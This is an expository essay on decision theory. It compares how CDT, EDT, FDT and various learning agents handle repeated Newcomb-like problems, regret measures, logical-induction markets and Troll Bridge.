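The buyer has lost $100, yet the queries show an average profit of 50 cents per purchase, which is exactly C for a buyer evenly split between the boxes. The queries therefore confirm the figure that leads the buyer to keep buying, and V appears only in the buyer's own accounts.

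Noticing the pattern wouldn't help, because a perfect seller would foresee any switch the buyer made in response.

Another buyer never sees inside the boxes it doesn't buy. It tries box 1 and loses $1, tries box 2 and loses $1, then declines and loses nothing. Declining now has the best average payoff, so it declines from then on. It loses $2 in total, while the buyer that also saw inside the boxes it didn't buy lost $100.

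The extra evidence misleads the buyer only because the buyer averages it over all the days together. If the buyer sorted the full record by what it did each day, it would find that box 1 was empty on all 50 days the buyer took it and full on all 50 days the buyer left it. That comparison is the bracketed term in the formula for the gap, so the record contains both C and V. When nobody is predicting the choice, the averages for the two groups of days are about the same, and pooling them lets an agent learn faster. A follower of CDT can make the comparison and know exactly how much it will lose, but it can't use that knowledge when choosing a box under CDT.

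### Two kinds of regret

Computer scientists often score a learning algorithm by its regret, which is how much better some fixed policy would have done. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) distinguish two measures of regret, which give different results for the alternating buyer.

External regret uses the payoffs as they were recorded. With the recorded contents, always buying box 1 would have lost $1 on 50 days and gained $2 on the other 50, for a profit of $50. The buyer lost $100, so its external regret is $150.

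Policy regret uses what the fixed policy would have earned if the agent had followed it and the other side had responded to it. A buyer that took box 1 every day would have found it empty every day.

| Policy | On the recorded contents | If actually followed |
|---|---|---|
| Always buy box 1 | +$50 | −$100 |
| Always buy box 2 | +$50 | −$100 |
| Never buy | $0 | $0 |

The best of these policies is never to buy, which would have saved the buyer $100, so its policy regret is $100.

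Arora and colleagues object that external regret compares the player with someone who secretly plays one sequence of actions while the adversary reacts to another, which is "not a feasible situation." They also point out that an algorithm can keep its external regret low by provoking the adversary into making every action equally bad, in which case it is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad." *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also says that external regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts to the player.

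The box game gives an even plainer reason for doubt. A buyer that declines every day keeps all its money, but each evening it learns that both boxes held $3. With those contents, buying box 1 every day would have earned $200, so the buyer's external regret is $200, and by this measure it did worse than the buyer that lost $100.

The $150 figure depends on holding each day's contents fixed. Arora and colleagues describe the adversary by a function that takes all the player's actions so far, including the current one, and returns a loss. If we build the seller's foresight into that function, the player always loses $1 by buying either box, and external regret is $100, the same as policy regret. We get $150 only if we take the payoffs from the boxes as she filled them, as a query does.

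In repeated Newcomb's problem, two-boxing gives lower external regret and one-boxing gives lower policy regret. With Demski's amounts of $1 and $10 and a perfect predictor, an agent that one-boxes 100 times earns $1,000 and has an external regret of $100, because the two boxes together always held a dollar more than the one it took. An agent that two-boxes 100 times earns $100 and has no external regret, but its policy regret is $900. Someone who defends two-boxing can accept these figures and say that only external regret measures how well the agent chose.

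Policy regret is also harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues prove that for any learner there is an adversary against which its policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The adversary picks an action that the learner might take in round 1. If the learner takes it, the adversary makes every later round as bad as possible whatever the learner does, so the learner's external regret is zero.

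If an adversary remembers only the last few rounds, the learner can repeat each action for a block of rounds longer than the adversary's memory and treat the block's average payoff as a single observation. Most of the block then shows how the adversary responds to a learner who keeps taking that action. This makes learning slower. If external regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the method guarantees only that policy regret grows no faster than the two-thirds power. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

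Suppose the seller can't predict the buyer's choice and just assumes it will be the same as yesterday's. A buyer that takes box 1 ten days in a row finds it empty on at least nine of them, so a buyer using the block method learns to stop buying. But a buyer that alternated between the boxes would find $3 every day after the first. Low policy regret means only that the learner did well compared with the policies on the list, which here contained only constant policies.

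### What unpredictable choices change

No deterministic buyer can keep its external regret below $150 over the 100 days. On any day it buys a box, the recorded profits of the two boxes are −$1 and +$2, which total $1. On any day it declines, they total $4. The total over 100 days is therefore at least $100, so at least one box has a recorded profit of $50 or more. A buyer that bought every day has lost $100, so its regret is at least $150. Each day of declining saves the buyer $1 but raises the $50 minimum for the better box by $1.50, so declining cannot bring the regret below $150.

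*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* makes the same point with a simpler offer. One option pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain option, and 0 if it doesn't. Whichever option a deterministic agent takes, the other would have paid 1/2 more.

If the agent can choose at random in a way the environment can't foresee, known algorithms bring external regret per round towards zero. In the box game, a buyer that tosses a fair coin makes 50 cents a day on average, as it did in the one-shot offer. C and V are now equal because the seller no longer has information about the buyer's next choice, even though the buyer hasn't learned anything about her.

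But randomising doesn't guarantee low policy regret. Arora and colleagues consider EXP3, a popular algorithm that chooses at random and gives more weight to actions that have done well. An adversary can run a copy of EXP3 and set the loss for each action equal to the probability that EXP3 will take it. The probabilities then even out, and with two actions EXP3 loses half a unit per round indefinitely. A player that stuck to either action would have lost far less, because the adversary's copy would have given that action a lower and lower probability, and its loss would have fallen to match.

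### Judging a learner by its own estimates

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* avoids regret by leaving the payoffs of untaken options undefined. In each round the agent chooses an option and states what it expects to get. The theory sets two long-run requirements for the agent.

The agent must not overestimate, which means its average estimate may not stay above its average payoff. The alternating buyer violates this requirement because it expects 50 cents each day and gets −$1, for a total overestimate of $150. But an agent could satisfy the requirement by expecting −$1 and continuing to buy, so the theory also requires it to test rival hypotheses. Each hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised payoff. If the promised payoff keeps exceeding the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the recommended option. It may go on rejecting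 the hypothesis only if the payoffs in those tests fall short of the promised payoffs by an ever larger total.

The paper restricts payoffs to between 0 and 1, but the reasoning also applies to the seller's boxes. The hypothesis "Decline and get $0" is always accurate, so the agent must eventually expect at least $0. Since it may not overestimate, it must also earn at least $0 on average, which it can do only by declining in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The queries support the hypothesis "Buy box 1 and make 50 cents", but each time the agent tests it, the agent earns $1.50 less than predicted and so may reject it. The $3 that somebody finds in box 1 in other rounds makes no difference, because the agent wasn't following the hypothesis in those rounds.

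Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer use an auction to prove that such agents can exist. Each hypothesis bids the payoff it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the actual payoff. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, although small allowances let them bid again from time to time.

An agent of this kind learns to one-box when Newcomb's problem is repeated, and it ends up agreeing with EDT in most of the simple cases philosophers discuss. The paper argues against requiring low external regret, even when the agent can randomise, and uses a variant of Newcomb's problem to explain why. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the first of two options. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more than the first.

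| p | Average payoff | External regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The agent earns the most by always taking the first option, but it minimises its regret by never taking it. Two-boxers will say this is Newcomb's problem again, and that the agent who never takes the first option has chosen well despite earning less. The argument against minimising regret is more persuasive in the box game, where an agent that minimises regret without randomising pays for empty boxes.

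The theory constrains only what happens in the long run and doesn't specify what a buyer who meets the seller once should do. A causal decision theorist could therefore accept it as an account of learning and still reject what it suggests about a single choice.

### A player who never leaves

In *CDT going bonkers forever*, Stuart Armstrong describes a game in which a player who fails to learn can lose an unlimited amount. In each round, the player says "zero", "one" or "leave", and leaving ends the game. If the player names the number that a predictor has forecast, the player loses 1 and plays another round. If the player names the other number, the player gains 3 and the game ends.

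Whatever the player believes about the forecast, at least one number has a chance of 1/2 or more of being different from it. For that number,

C ≥ 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1

Leaving is worth 0, so CDT always recommends another round. Against a perfect predictor, a player who follows CDT loses 1 per round forever. A player who follows EDT leaves after seeing enough matches.

A player could keep playing in the hope that the predictor will eventually be wrong. If the predictor is wrong with probability w in each round, the player loses (1 − w)/w on average before it wins 3, so its average total is 4 − 1/w. This is positive only if the predictor is wrong more than a quarter of the time. If the predictor is wrong one time in ten, the player loses 6 overall on average.

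One reader answered that an agent this unsuccessful should notice that its causal model is wrong. Armstrong's own proposal, *ACDT*, develops that idea. The agent follows CDT, but its diagrams of what influences what may include arrows that don't stand for ordinary causation, such as one from its choice to an earlier prediction. It uses its experience to work out which diagram fits its world.

Suppose the player starts 1% confident that there is an arrow from its choice to the forecast, and thinks each match has a 50% chance if there is no arrow. Each match then doubles the odds that there is an arrow. After six matches the odds are 64 to 99, and the player stays. After seven they are 128 to 99, so naming a number has a negative expected utility and the player leaves.

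A causal decision theorist can explain the matches by a common cause rather than by chance. The player's habits, or its source code, may cause both the number it names and the forecast. A diagram with this common cause also predicts a match in every round, so the record is no evidence for the extra arrow over the common cause. In that diagram, naming a different number wouldn't change the forecast, so CDT still recommends playing, even when the player is certain that it will lose the next round. Armstrong's extra arrow is therefore better understood as a change to the decision rule than as the agent's discovery about causes. *ACDT* concedes that the proposal is inelegant, and claims only that it is simple to specify and draws attention to how an agent infers the diagram.

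Another reader, in *Since when does CDT include backtracking on noticing other people's predictive inconsistency?*, objected that the game works only against an older version of CDT. The version this reader considers sensible already includes an agent's reasoning about its own deliberation. But the accounts of deliberation that Skyrms and Joyce developed lead the player to even odds between the two numbers, where each has an expected utility of 1, rather than to leaving. As in Damascus, the outcome then depends on whether the predictor can foresee how the player breaks the tie.

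A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that the presence of predictors is enough to make CDT fail, and cited everyday evidence such as people cooperating in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas or paying workers in advance. This evidence is weak because kindness and concern for reputation could explain the same behaviour without prediction.

### A hypothesis that is right and makes no money

Demski runs into a similar obstacle in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* when he asks what an agent would learn from playing Newcomb's problem repeatedly. His agent forms beliefs by logical induction, which works like a market where beliefs are prices and traders who predict well gain money and influence. Each action has a contract on what the agent would get by taking it.

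Demski calls the CDT figures from the one-shot problem the "physical causality" hypothesis and the EDT figures ($10 for one-boxing and $1 for two-boxing) the "logical causality" hypothesis. A round can test them only if the agent is unsure what it will do. When the agent is equally likely to take either action, the physical hypothesis predicts $5 for one-boxing and $6 for two-boxing, while the logical hypothesis predicts the exact payoff of whichever action the agent takes.

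Demski thinks traders who believe the logical hypothesis can't get rich. Suppose the physical hypothesis dominates the market and the agent is evenly split. One of these traders buys the one-boxing contract for $5 and sells the two-boxing contract for $6.

| What the agent does | One-boxing contract moves to | Two-boxing contract moves to | Trader's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | $10 | $11 | +$5 − $5 = $0 |
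| Two-boxes | $0 | $1 | −$5 + $5 = $0 |

If the agent one-boxes, its $10 payoff settles the contract on that action, but nothing settles the contract on two-boxing. Most traders now know that the big box was full, so they believe that taking both boxes would have paid $11. No later experience contradicts this belief, so the price of the two-boxing contract can stay at $11 forever. The trader was right about one-boxing, but loses as much on the two-boxing contract as it gained on the other.

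Demski leaves open whether such traders lose money or break even, and whether a cleverer strategy could make a profit. In this example they break even on average whatever stakes they choose, because a larger bet on either contract gains in one row what it loses in the other.

If the market instead refunds every bet on an action the agent doesn't take, the logical trader makes $5 in both rows and soon dominates the market. Demski considers a rule like this as one way to make an agent's counterfactual expectations match its conditional ones. He regards the failure to learn under the original rule as pathological, but reports that a colleague once defended it. The colleague argued that an agent that one-boxes only as an experiment could reasonably believe that the predictor fills the big box only for experimenters. The agent would then expect one-boxing for its own sake to pay nothing, and no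 experiment could show otherwise.

Demski's agent never looks inside the boxes it leaves. If it opened them, as in the one-shot problem, it would see that the contents really are worth $11, and that this is not just a belief that persists because it is never tested. A query would settle the two-boxing contract at $11, and the logical trader would have to pay.

The logical hypothesis is false as a claim about the contents of the boxes, but true as a claim about what agents take home when they two-box. Traders gain by being right about the contents if their bets stand whatever the agent does, and by being right about what the agent takes home if their bets are refundable. An agent can't learn from more rounds of play which kind of bet should guide its choices.

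This matters for agents that people train. Demski notes that an agent can't see on its own what untaken actions would have paid, but that a human overseer could supply some of this feedback. The overseer would have to decide whether to report $11 or $1 for two-boxing. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that tries to maximise the score an overseer gives it. If the overseer calculates the score as an expected utility, the agent's behaviour can depend on the overseer's decision theory as well as its own.

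### A predictor that knows only the odds

In the seller's game, a learner that sees only its own payoffs found V because the seller foresaw each particular choice. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond to the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each action, rather than to the action it draws. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the small box holds $5, and the chance that the big box holds $10 equals the agent's probability of one-boxing.

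| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $15 | $10 |
| 0.5 | $5 | $10 | $7.50 |
| 0.1 | $1 | $6 | $5.50 |
| 0 | $0 | $5 | $5 |

Whatever its current policy, the agent gets $5 more on average when it two-boxes. A learner that compares its own payoffs therefore shifts towards two-boxing and ends up with $5 a round, although it could have had $10. C and V are equal throughout, as they are with the reflective oracle, because the predictor knows only the odds of each action. So an agent can earn half of what was available even when every action yields exactly what it expects.

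Bell and colleagues add in a footnote that if the predictor forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, the game is an ordinary learning problem. One-boxing then pays more on average, and a standard learning algorithm will learn to do it. An earlier experiment fits that description, though it may have set the game up differently. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports that unmodified learning algorithms reached the solution with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem, which in Nozick's presentation is one-boxing.

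The main theorem of Bell and colleagues is that if a learner estimates the payoff of each action and comes to choose the one with the highest estimate, any policy it settles on is ratifiable. Otherwise some other action would pay more under that policy, and the learner would come to estimate that action's payoff as higher and move away from the policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time.

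Ratifiable policies aren't always bad. In the researchers' version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy when Death knows only the odds. But a learner that usually takes the action it currently rates highest, and occasionally experiments, never gives the two cities equal probability, so its policy never settles. A learner whose choices gradually become less random can do better. In tests on a variant where being caught in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0 and escaping pays 10, such a learner reliably found the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, as long as its randomness declined slowly enough.

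Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy repels this learner, and prove that its policy almost surely never converges. They suspect the same of rock-paper-scissors when a loss subtracts ten times what a win adds and the opponent plays with the learner's own probabilities. In their simulations of this game, the learner cycles through the three throws.

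Their practical example is self-driving cars that choose at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style a car is using that day, so they treat it the same either way. In the records, careful days have fewer accidents but somewhat longer trips. If the cars then drive carefully every day, people learn that they can cut in front of them. Comparing days can't reveal this disadvantage, because it depends on how often the cars are careful and not on how they drive that day. To detect it, a learner would have to compare whole policies, each followed long enough for other drivers to react. Bell and colleagues report that earlier studies usually found that a learner that assigns values to policies converges to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility.

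The later paper *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) widens the range of environments by letting an environment keep a copy of the agent and run it on a history that never happened, such as one in which every reward was zero. The environments of Bell and colleagues are the special case in which this imagined history differs from the real one only in the latest observation. *Extending Environments* counts one-boxing as the optimal strategy when Newcomb's problem is written in either form.

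In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small learner for one-step problems. It keeps a set of possible models of its environment, without always assigning probabilities to them, and picks the policy whose worst expected payoff across the set is highest. They report that it finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem, where agents following classical decision theories do worse. By "optimal" they mean the policy with the highest payoff, a standard that two-boxers reject. Oesterheld and Conitzer's cautious buyer also chose by the worst case, but it two-boxed because it held the contents of the boxes fixed while comparing actions. So for a cautious agent to one-box, its models also have to let the contents vary with the policy it is evaluating.

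## Changing the question to what a different procedure would have earned

The queries so far hold fixed what was settled before the choice, including the prediction. When the environment is a program and the predictor works by running the agent's code, we can also ask what an agent with a different decision procedure would have earned in the same environment.

In Oesterheld's version of the Adversarial Offer, the seller predicts the buyer's choice by running a copy of the buyer's program on Sunday and tossing coins that make her right 75% of the time. When she is wrong, she is equally likely to have predicted either of the other two options. The buyer's program runs again on Tuesday to decide the purchase, so the environment calls the same program twice.

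An act query leaves Sunday alone and overwrites only the output of Tuesday's call. This is the kind of query used in the earlier cases. A procedure query puts another program in both places and runs the environment again from Sunday, with the same coin tosses. Suppose the buyer's program always buys box 1. Averaged over the coins, the answers are:

| Query | Box 1 | Box 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
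| Replace the act on Tuesday | −$0.25 | +$1.63 | $0 |
| Replace the program from Sunday | −$0.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |

Box 2 is full unless the seller predicted that the buyer would choose it. When the copy chose box 1, she makes that prediction one time in eight, so the expected value of box 2 under an act query is 0.875 × 3 − 1, or about $1.63. But if the buyer's program had been written to always buy box 2, the copy would have chosen box 2 as well, and the box would have been empty 75% of the time.

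A procedure query runs the environment as it would run for an agent with the new program, so its average answer is that agent's realised expected utility. This is also V for the action the program outputs, because the seller is equally accurate whatever the output. The $1.63 applies to a buyer whose copy chose box 1 on Sunday and who takes box 2 on Tuesday. No deterministic program can make both choices when given the same inputs.

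The two kinds of query agree about box 1, the box the buyer actually takes. Fallenstein and colleagues' condition constrains W_A only at the actual action, so it can't determine which kind of query to use. Both kinds are well defined once the environment is code. Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* formally defines intervening on a program, first for deterministic programs and then for those that use random numbers.

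A procedure query matches V in the offer only because the seller runs the procedure. Suppose she instead judges buyers by their shoes, which predict well what people buy. Replacing the buyer's program doesn't change the buyer's shoes, so the boxes stay as they were and both queries return the same figures. Similarly, if someone replaced everyone's procedure with "always smoke" in the lesion example, half the population would still have the lesion and the average would be −45, which equals C(smoke), whereas V(smoke) is −75.

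### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) turns this kind of question into a rule for choosing. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, taking into account everywhere that output is computed, including by a predictor.

A graph with an arrow from each variable to whatever it influences shows how FDT differs from CDT. To evaluate an act, a follower of CDT cuts the arrows leading into the act, sets its value and recalculates everything downstream. The prediction isn't downstream, so it stays the same. A follower of FDT adds a variable for the output of their decision procedure, with arrows to both the act and the prediction, and sets that variable instead. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) describes an earlier theory, timeless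 decision theory, in the same way.

With Newcomb's original sums and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, FDT values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. These are the same as the values of V, but FDT disagrees with EDT about the smoking lesion. FDT recommends smoking, because the lesion doesn't depend on anyone's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares defend treating the two cases differently by arguing that a follower of CDT would want to bind itself to one-box before the prediction, but would see no point in binding itself not to smoke.

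In another of their cases, FDT and EDT disagree even when the agent knows itself perfectly. An honest predictor finds out whether termites have infested the agent's house, which would cost the agent $1,000,000. She sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of the following is true: there are no termites and the agent will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and the agent will refuse. Once the letter arrives, V is −$1,000 for paying and −$1,000,000 for refusing, so EDT recommends paying.

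Suppose one house in a hundred has termites. An agent whose procedure is to pay loses an average of $10,000 to termites and $990 to the predictor, while one whose procedure is to refuse loses only the $10,000. An agent who refuses gets the letter only when the house has termites, but refusing doesn't make termites more likely. FDT and CDT both recommend refusing.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use the choice of query to explain what they think is wrong with CDT. They imagine a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 after facing a perfect predictor and says that one-boxing would have left him with nothing. They think he is wrong, because the predictor would then have filled the box. His answer to the act query is correct, and so is their answer to the procedure query, but this doesn't settle which query he should have used to choose.

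FDT also differs from a procedure query as defined here. An agent using FDT asks what would happen if its procedure gave a different output, which is logically impossible for a deterministic procedure given the same input. To avoid this, Yudkowsky and Soares consider having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different procedure. They reject this because the agent would still have to imagine everyone who predicts its actual procedure making different predictions, and would need an account of how to do that.

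Someone who has the whole environment as code can replace the buyer's program wherever it occurs, but may miss versions that are written differently. If the seller has rewritten the buyer's program in another programming language, a search for the original text won't find her version, although it computes the same thing. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators of different designs that must give the same answer to the same sum. An agent inside the environment has an even harder task, because it has to work out these dependencies from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

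Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, reports that FDT also performs well on classic problems from game theory, and compares it with rival theories in an evolutionary environment. But if evolution favours whichever procedure earns the most, using this comparison to judge the theories assumes that we should compare procedures, which a two-boxer disputes.

### Setting the decision theory for a whole population

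FDT leaves the agent to work out what depends on its procedure. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, puts that dependence into the model. He writes a decision problem as a set of equations, one for each variable, and includes a variable D for the decision theory the agent follows. He then asks what average utility a population would get if someone set D to the same theory for everyone, as a policy-maker might try to do through education.

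In Newcomb's problem, D affects the act and may also affect the prediction. Let x be the small sum and z the large one, and let q be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing, which may differ between the theories. Sjölander assumes that agents have correct beliefs and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. The averages are then

Under CDT: x + z × (1 − q under CDT)

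Under EDT: z × (1 − q under EDT)

Write Δ for q under CDT minus q under EDT. Followers of EDT do better when z × Δ is more than x, that is, when

Δ > x/z

With Demski's $1 and $10, Δ has to be more than 0.1.

| q under CDT | q under EDT | Δ | Average under CDT | Average under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.9 | $1.50 | $9.50 |
| 55% | 50% | 0.05 | $5.50 | $5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | $6 | $5 |

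A predictor can be very accurate even if Δ is zero. Suppose she looks only at people's family backgrounds, and almost everyone's background determines which theory they hold. One-boxers would then usually find $10, and EDT would recommend one-boxing. But converting a two-boxer to EDT wouldn't change his background, so he would get nothing instead of $1. Δ measures how the prediction would change if someone changed a person's theory, which can't be inferred from how well predictions match acts in the existing population. Many statements of Newcomb's problem specify only the predictor's accuracy, so they don't settle which theory would earn more by this measure.

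The best procedure may also involve chance. Suppose the predictor responds only to an agent's probability p of two-boxing, and predicts two-boxing with probability p². With Demski's sums, the average payoff is p + 10(1 − p²), which is highest when p is 0.05. The agent then averages about $10.03, slightly more than the $10 it would get by always one-boxing. Sjölander derives the general condition that, at the best mixture, a small increase in p raises the probability of a two-boxing prediction by x/z times as much.

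Sjölander also proposes a "personal decision theory", under which an agent maximises its own counterfactual utility instead of a population average. An agent with correct beliefs about its own counterfactual utilities would know the answer to every act query in advance. Sjölander proves that no theory does better by his measure if beliefs are correct and the choice of theory affects utility only through the act. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition when D affects the prediction. The Adversarial Offer is also hard to reconcile with the first, because a buyer that knew what was in each box would buy a full one every time, and the seller could not then predict its choice correctly 75% of the time.

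A causal decision theorist could also change what counts as a cause, rather than what the agent intervenes on. *Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* (2022) distinguishes "temporal CDT", which treats causes as physical processes ordered in time, from a view on which causal arrows represent constraints on what can vary in a system. It describes an adversary who tricks a follower of temporal CDT into choosing badly in a bandit problem, a choice among options with unknown payoffs, like slot machines. To decide which way the arrows in a decision problem should point, it proposes an axiom that takes the agent's own perspective into account. It reports that the resulting "structural CDT" avoids the trap and beats temporal CDT in several standard problems.

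If such an axiom allows an arrow from a choice to an earlier prediction, a theory can keep CDT's formula and still recommend one-boxing. Armstrong's learner had such an arrow, which raises the same question of whether the arrow represents a discovery about causes or a change in the decision rule.

### An agent that must value every action

Both kinds of query involve deciding what to hold fixed, a problem that arises even without a predictor. Nisan's *counterfactuals thick and thin* gives an example in which you guess heads and a coin lands tails. If you had guessed tails, the coin would still have landed tails. That answer holds the coin's result fixed. If we instead hold fixed that the guess and the coin disagree, we get the silly answer that the coin would have landed heads.

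Nisan calls each choice of what to hold fixed a thin counterfactual. A thick counterfactual also specifies which choice is right. Causal knowledge is enough to make the right choice for the coin, but nobody has yet formalised a comparable rule for uncertainty about logic, such as not knowing what a known program will output. If the seller predicts perfectly, an act query holds fixed what is in the boxes, while a procedure query holds fixed that her prediction is right.

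*An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes a test that an agent can pass only by making good choices of this kind. The agent estimates the expected utility of every action, and the environment normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Nisan judges the agent by how much utility it gets and how accurate its estimate was for the action taken.

In a later version, the environment has these parts:

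- The hidden state, S. The environment draws it at random, with every value equally likely.
- Exploration, E. With a small probability ε, the environment ignores the agent's figures and takes a random action.
- The observation, O. Each observation stands for one combination of E and S, in a code that the agent doesn't know.
- The utility, U. Its probabilities depend only on the action taken and the hidden state.

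The agent also receives accurate joint probabilities for exploration, observations, actions and utility. These probabilities describe the agent's own behaviour, which depends on them, so Nisan uses reflective oracles to avoid an endless regress.

The agent can work out from its observation whether the environment is about to explore. If it isn't, and the agent can tell what it will choose, every other action has probability zero and an undefined V. The agent deals with this by supposing that an observation it might have seen while exploring goes with the same hidden state as the present one. This lets it use the payoffs of exploratory actions to value actions it won't take. It considers every possible way of matching the observations, calculates the utility it would expect from using each, and adopts the best.

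Suppose utility is bounded by Umax and the environment isn't exploring. Nisan's theorem then says that, with probability at least 1 − √ε, the agent's figure for the action taken is within

4 × Umax × √ε

of that action's true average payoff in the actual hidden state. If Umax is $10 and the environment explores once in 10,000 rounds, the error is less than 40 cents at least 99% of the time. If it explores once in 100 rounds, the theorem guarantees only an error below $4, at least 90% of the time.

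The proof works because the agent's figure mixes two kinds of evidence. Results from the times the agent itself chose this action after this observation are reliable, while results from exploration may mislead it because exploration may have matched the wrong observations. Exploration is rare, so the reliable evidence dominates unless the agent itself hardly ever takes this action after this observation. Such choices happen at most a fraction √ε of the time, which is why the theorem allows for exceptions.

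This theorem applies only to actions the agent takes. A companion theorem partly fills the gap by showing that, when the environment isn't exploring, the agent takes the best action for the hidden state. Misjudging the other actions then doesn't lower its payoff.

But the environment draws S without running the agent or using any forecast of it. This assumption rules out the Frustrater, the seller and Death. In each of those cases, S would have to include the prediction, and the probability of each prediction would depend on what the agent tends to do. When S is drawn independently, the agent's action gives it no further evidence about the state once it has made its observation, so C and V would agree wherever both are defined. Nisan's agent shows how to value actions one knows one won't take, but not which figure to use when a predictor makes C and V differ. Nisan hoped that a more general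 version might handle the prisoner's dilemma between twins.

A reader objected that exploration is a hack, since a good decision shouldn't depend on the agent sometimes taking an action it didn't intend. Nisan agreed, but was willing to rely on it for now. Exploration makes sense when an agent plays many rounds and can use what it learns, but here its purpose is to give every action a probability above zero.

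### Troll Bridge

Nisan's environment also gives the same utility for an action whether the agent chose it or exploration forced it, but in Troll Bridge the payoff depends on why the agent acts. The agent can stay where it is, for a utility of 0, or cross a bridge, for a utility of 10. If the agent crosses and its proof system is inconsistent, meaning that the system can prove a contradiction, a troll will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10 instead.

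Demski's *Troll Bridge* considers an agent that chooses by proving what its actions lead to. Its system is consistent as far as anyone knows, so it could apparently just cross. Yet it refuses, because it can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose I cross anyway. Staying yields 0, so I would cross only if I had also proved that crossing yields more than that.
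3. I would then have proved two different payoffs for crossing, so my system would be inconsistent. The troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would yield −10.
4. Therefore, if I can prove that crossing yields −10, it does yield −10.

According to Löb's theorem, if a system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can also prove the statement. The agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10, so it does not cross.

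An observer who saw this agent start to cross would be right to expect an explosion, since only an agent with inconsistent reasoning would cross. But crossing a bridge can't make a system of proof inconsistent. Demski, who has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion", compares the agent to a follower of EDT who gives up smoking because of the lesion. The agent doesn't lack self-knowledge, so the tickle defence doesn't help it.

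This is a problem for Demski, because his Dutch book argument requires an agent's counterfactual expectations to match its conditional ones, and in Troll Bridge the conditional ones go wrong. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he suggests that the two should agree in practice without the agent calculating one from the other. Suppose an agent has separate counterfactual expectations of 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Even if it had a proof that crossing yields −10, it could still cross because its counterfactual expectation was 10. Step 3 then fails, because crossing no longer shows that the agent's system is inconsistent. Without step 3, Löb's theorem doesn't apply, so the agent never gets the proof. Its conditional expectation for crossing stays at 10, the same as the counterfactual one, so a bookie has no difference to exploit. The two would differ only in the hypothetical case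 in step 1.

Demski calls the theory he is looking for restrictive counterfactual decision theory. Its rules should make an agent's counterfactual expectations approach its conditional ones as it learns from good feedback, but shouldn't force them to be equal at every moment. He contrasts it with a permissive theory, which requires little beyond a match between the counterfactual for the action taken and what actually happens. The permissive theory handles Troll Bridge easily, but it lets an agent two-box forever.

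Demski hasn't yet constructed the restrictive theory. It might use refundable bets like those that let his logical trader profit in repeated Newcomb's problem, but it would somehow have to prevent a proof about an action from settling the bet in advance. That would mean giving up the usual definition of a conditional probability, P(A and B) divided by P(B), even when P(B) is above zero. There is also a risk, which his example doesn't show, that an agent able to set aside a proof that crossing is disastrous would do so when the bridge really is rotten. Demski answers that the agent would set aside the proof only as long as crossing had never turned out badly, but an agent may not survive its first bad crossing.

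A human overseer could supply some of the missing information. Demski discusses a colleague's theorem about when an agent would choose a successor that reasons as it does, and points out that the theorem relies on feedback about untaken actions. He expects this feedback to be sparse, with people commenting mainly on expectations that look badly wrong. People are poor at giving numerical rewards and worse at estimating an action's total utility, which requires forecasting its distant effects. They might still set rough limits, for example by warning that an action would destroy something valuable, and such warnings would help with a rotten bridge.

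### Whether an agent chooses its procedure

A defender of CDT can accept the answer to every procedure query and still object that the query is about a different choice from the one the buyer faces. On Tuesday, the buyer chooses whether to take one of the two boxes or keep its dollar, not which program the seller ran on Sunday. On this view, procedure queries are useful to a programmer deciding what to build or to Sjölander's policy-maker, but not to an agent deciding what to do.

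Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue against CDT, but one of their examples supports this defence. A researcher can release a virus that will cost a computer trading agent $150 million unless it pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he predicts that the agent will pay. Once he has released it, CDT recommends paying. But if someone uses CDT to design the agent before the researcher makes his prediction, CDT recommends an agent that refuses. So when someone is choosing between procedures, CDT recommends the one that would do best.

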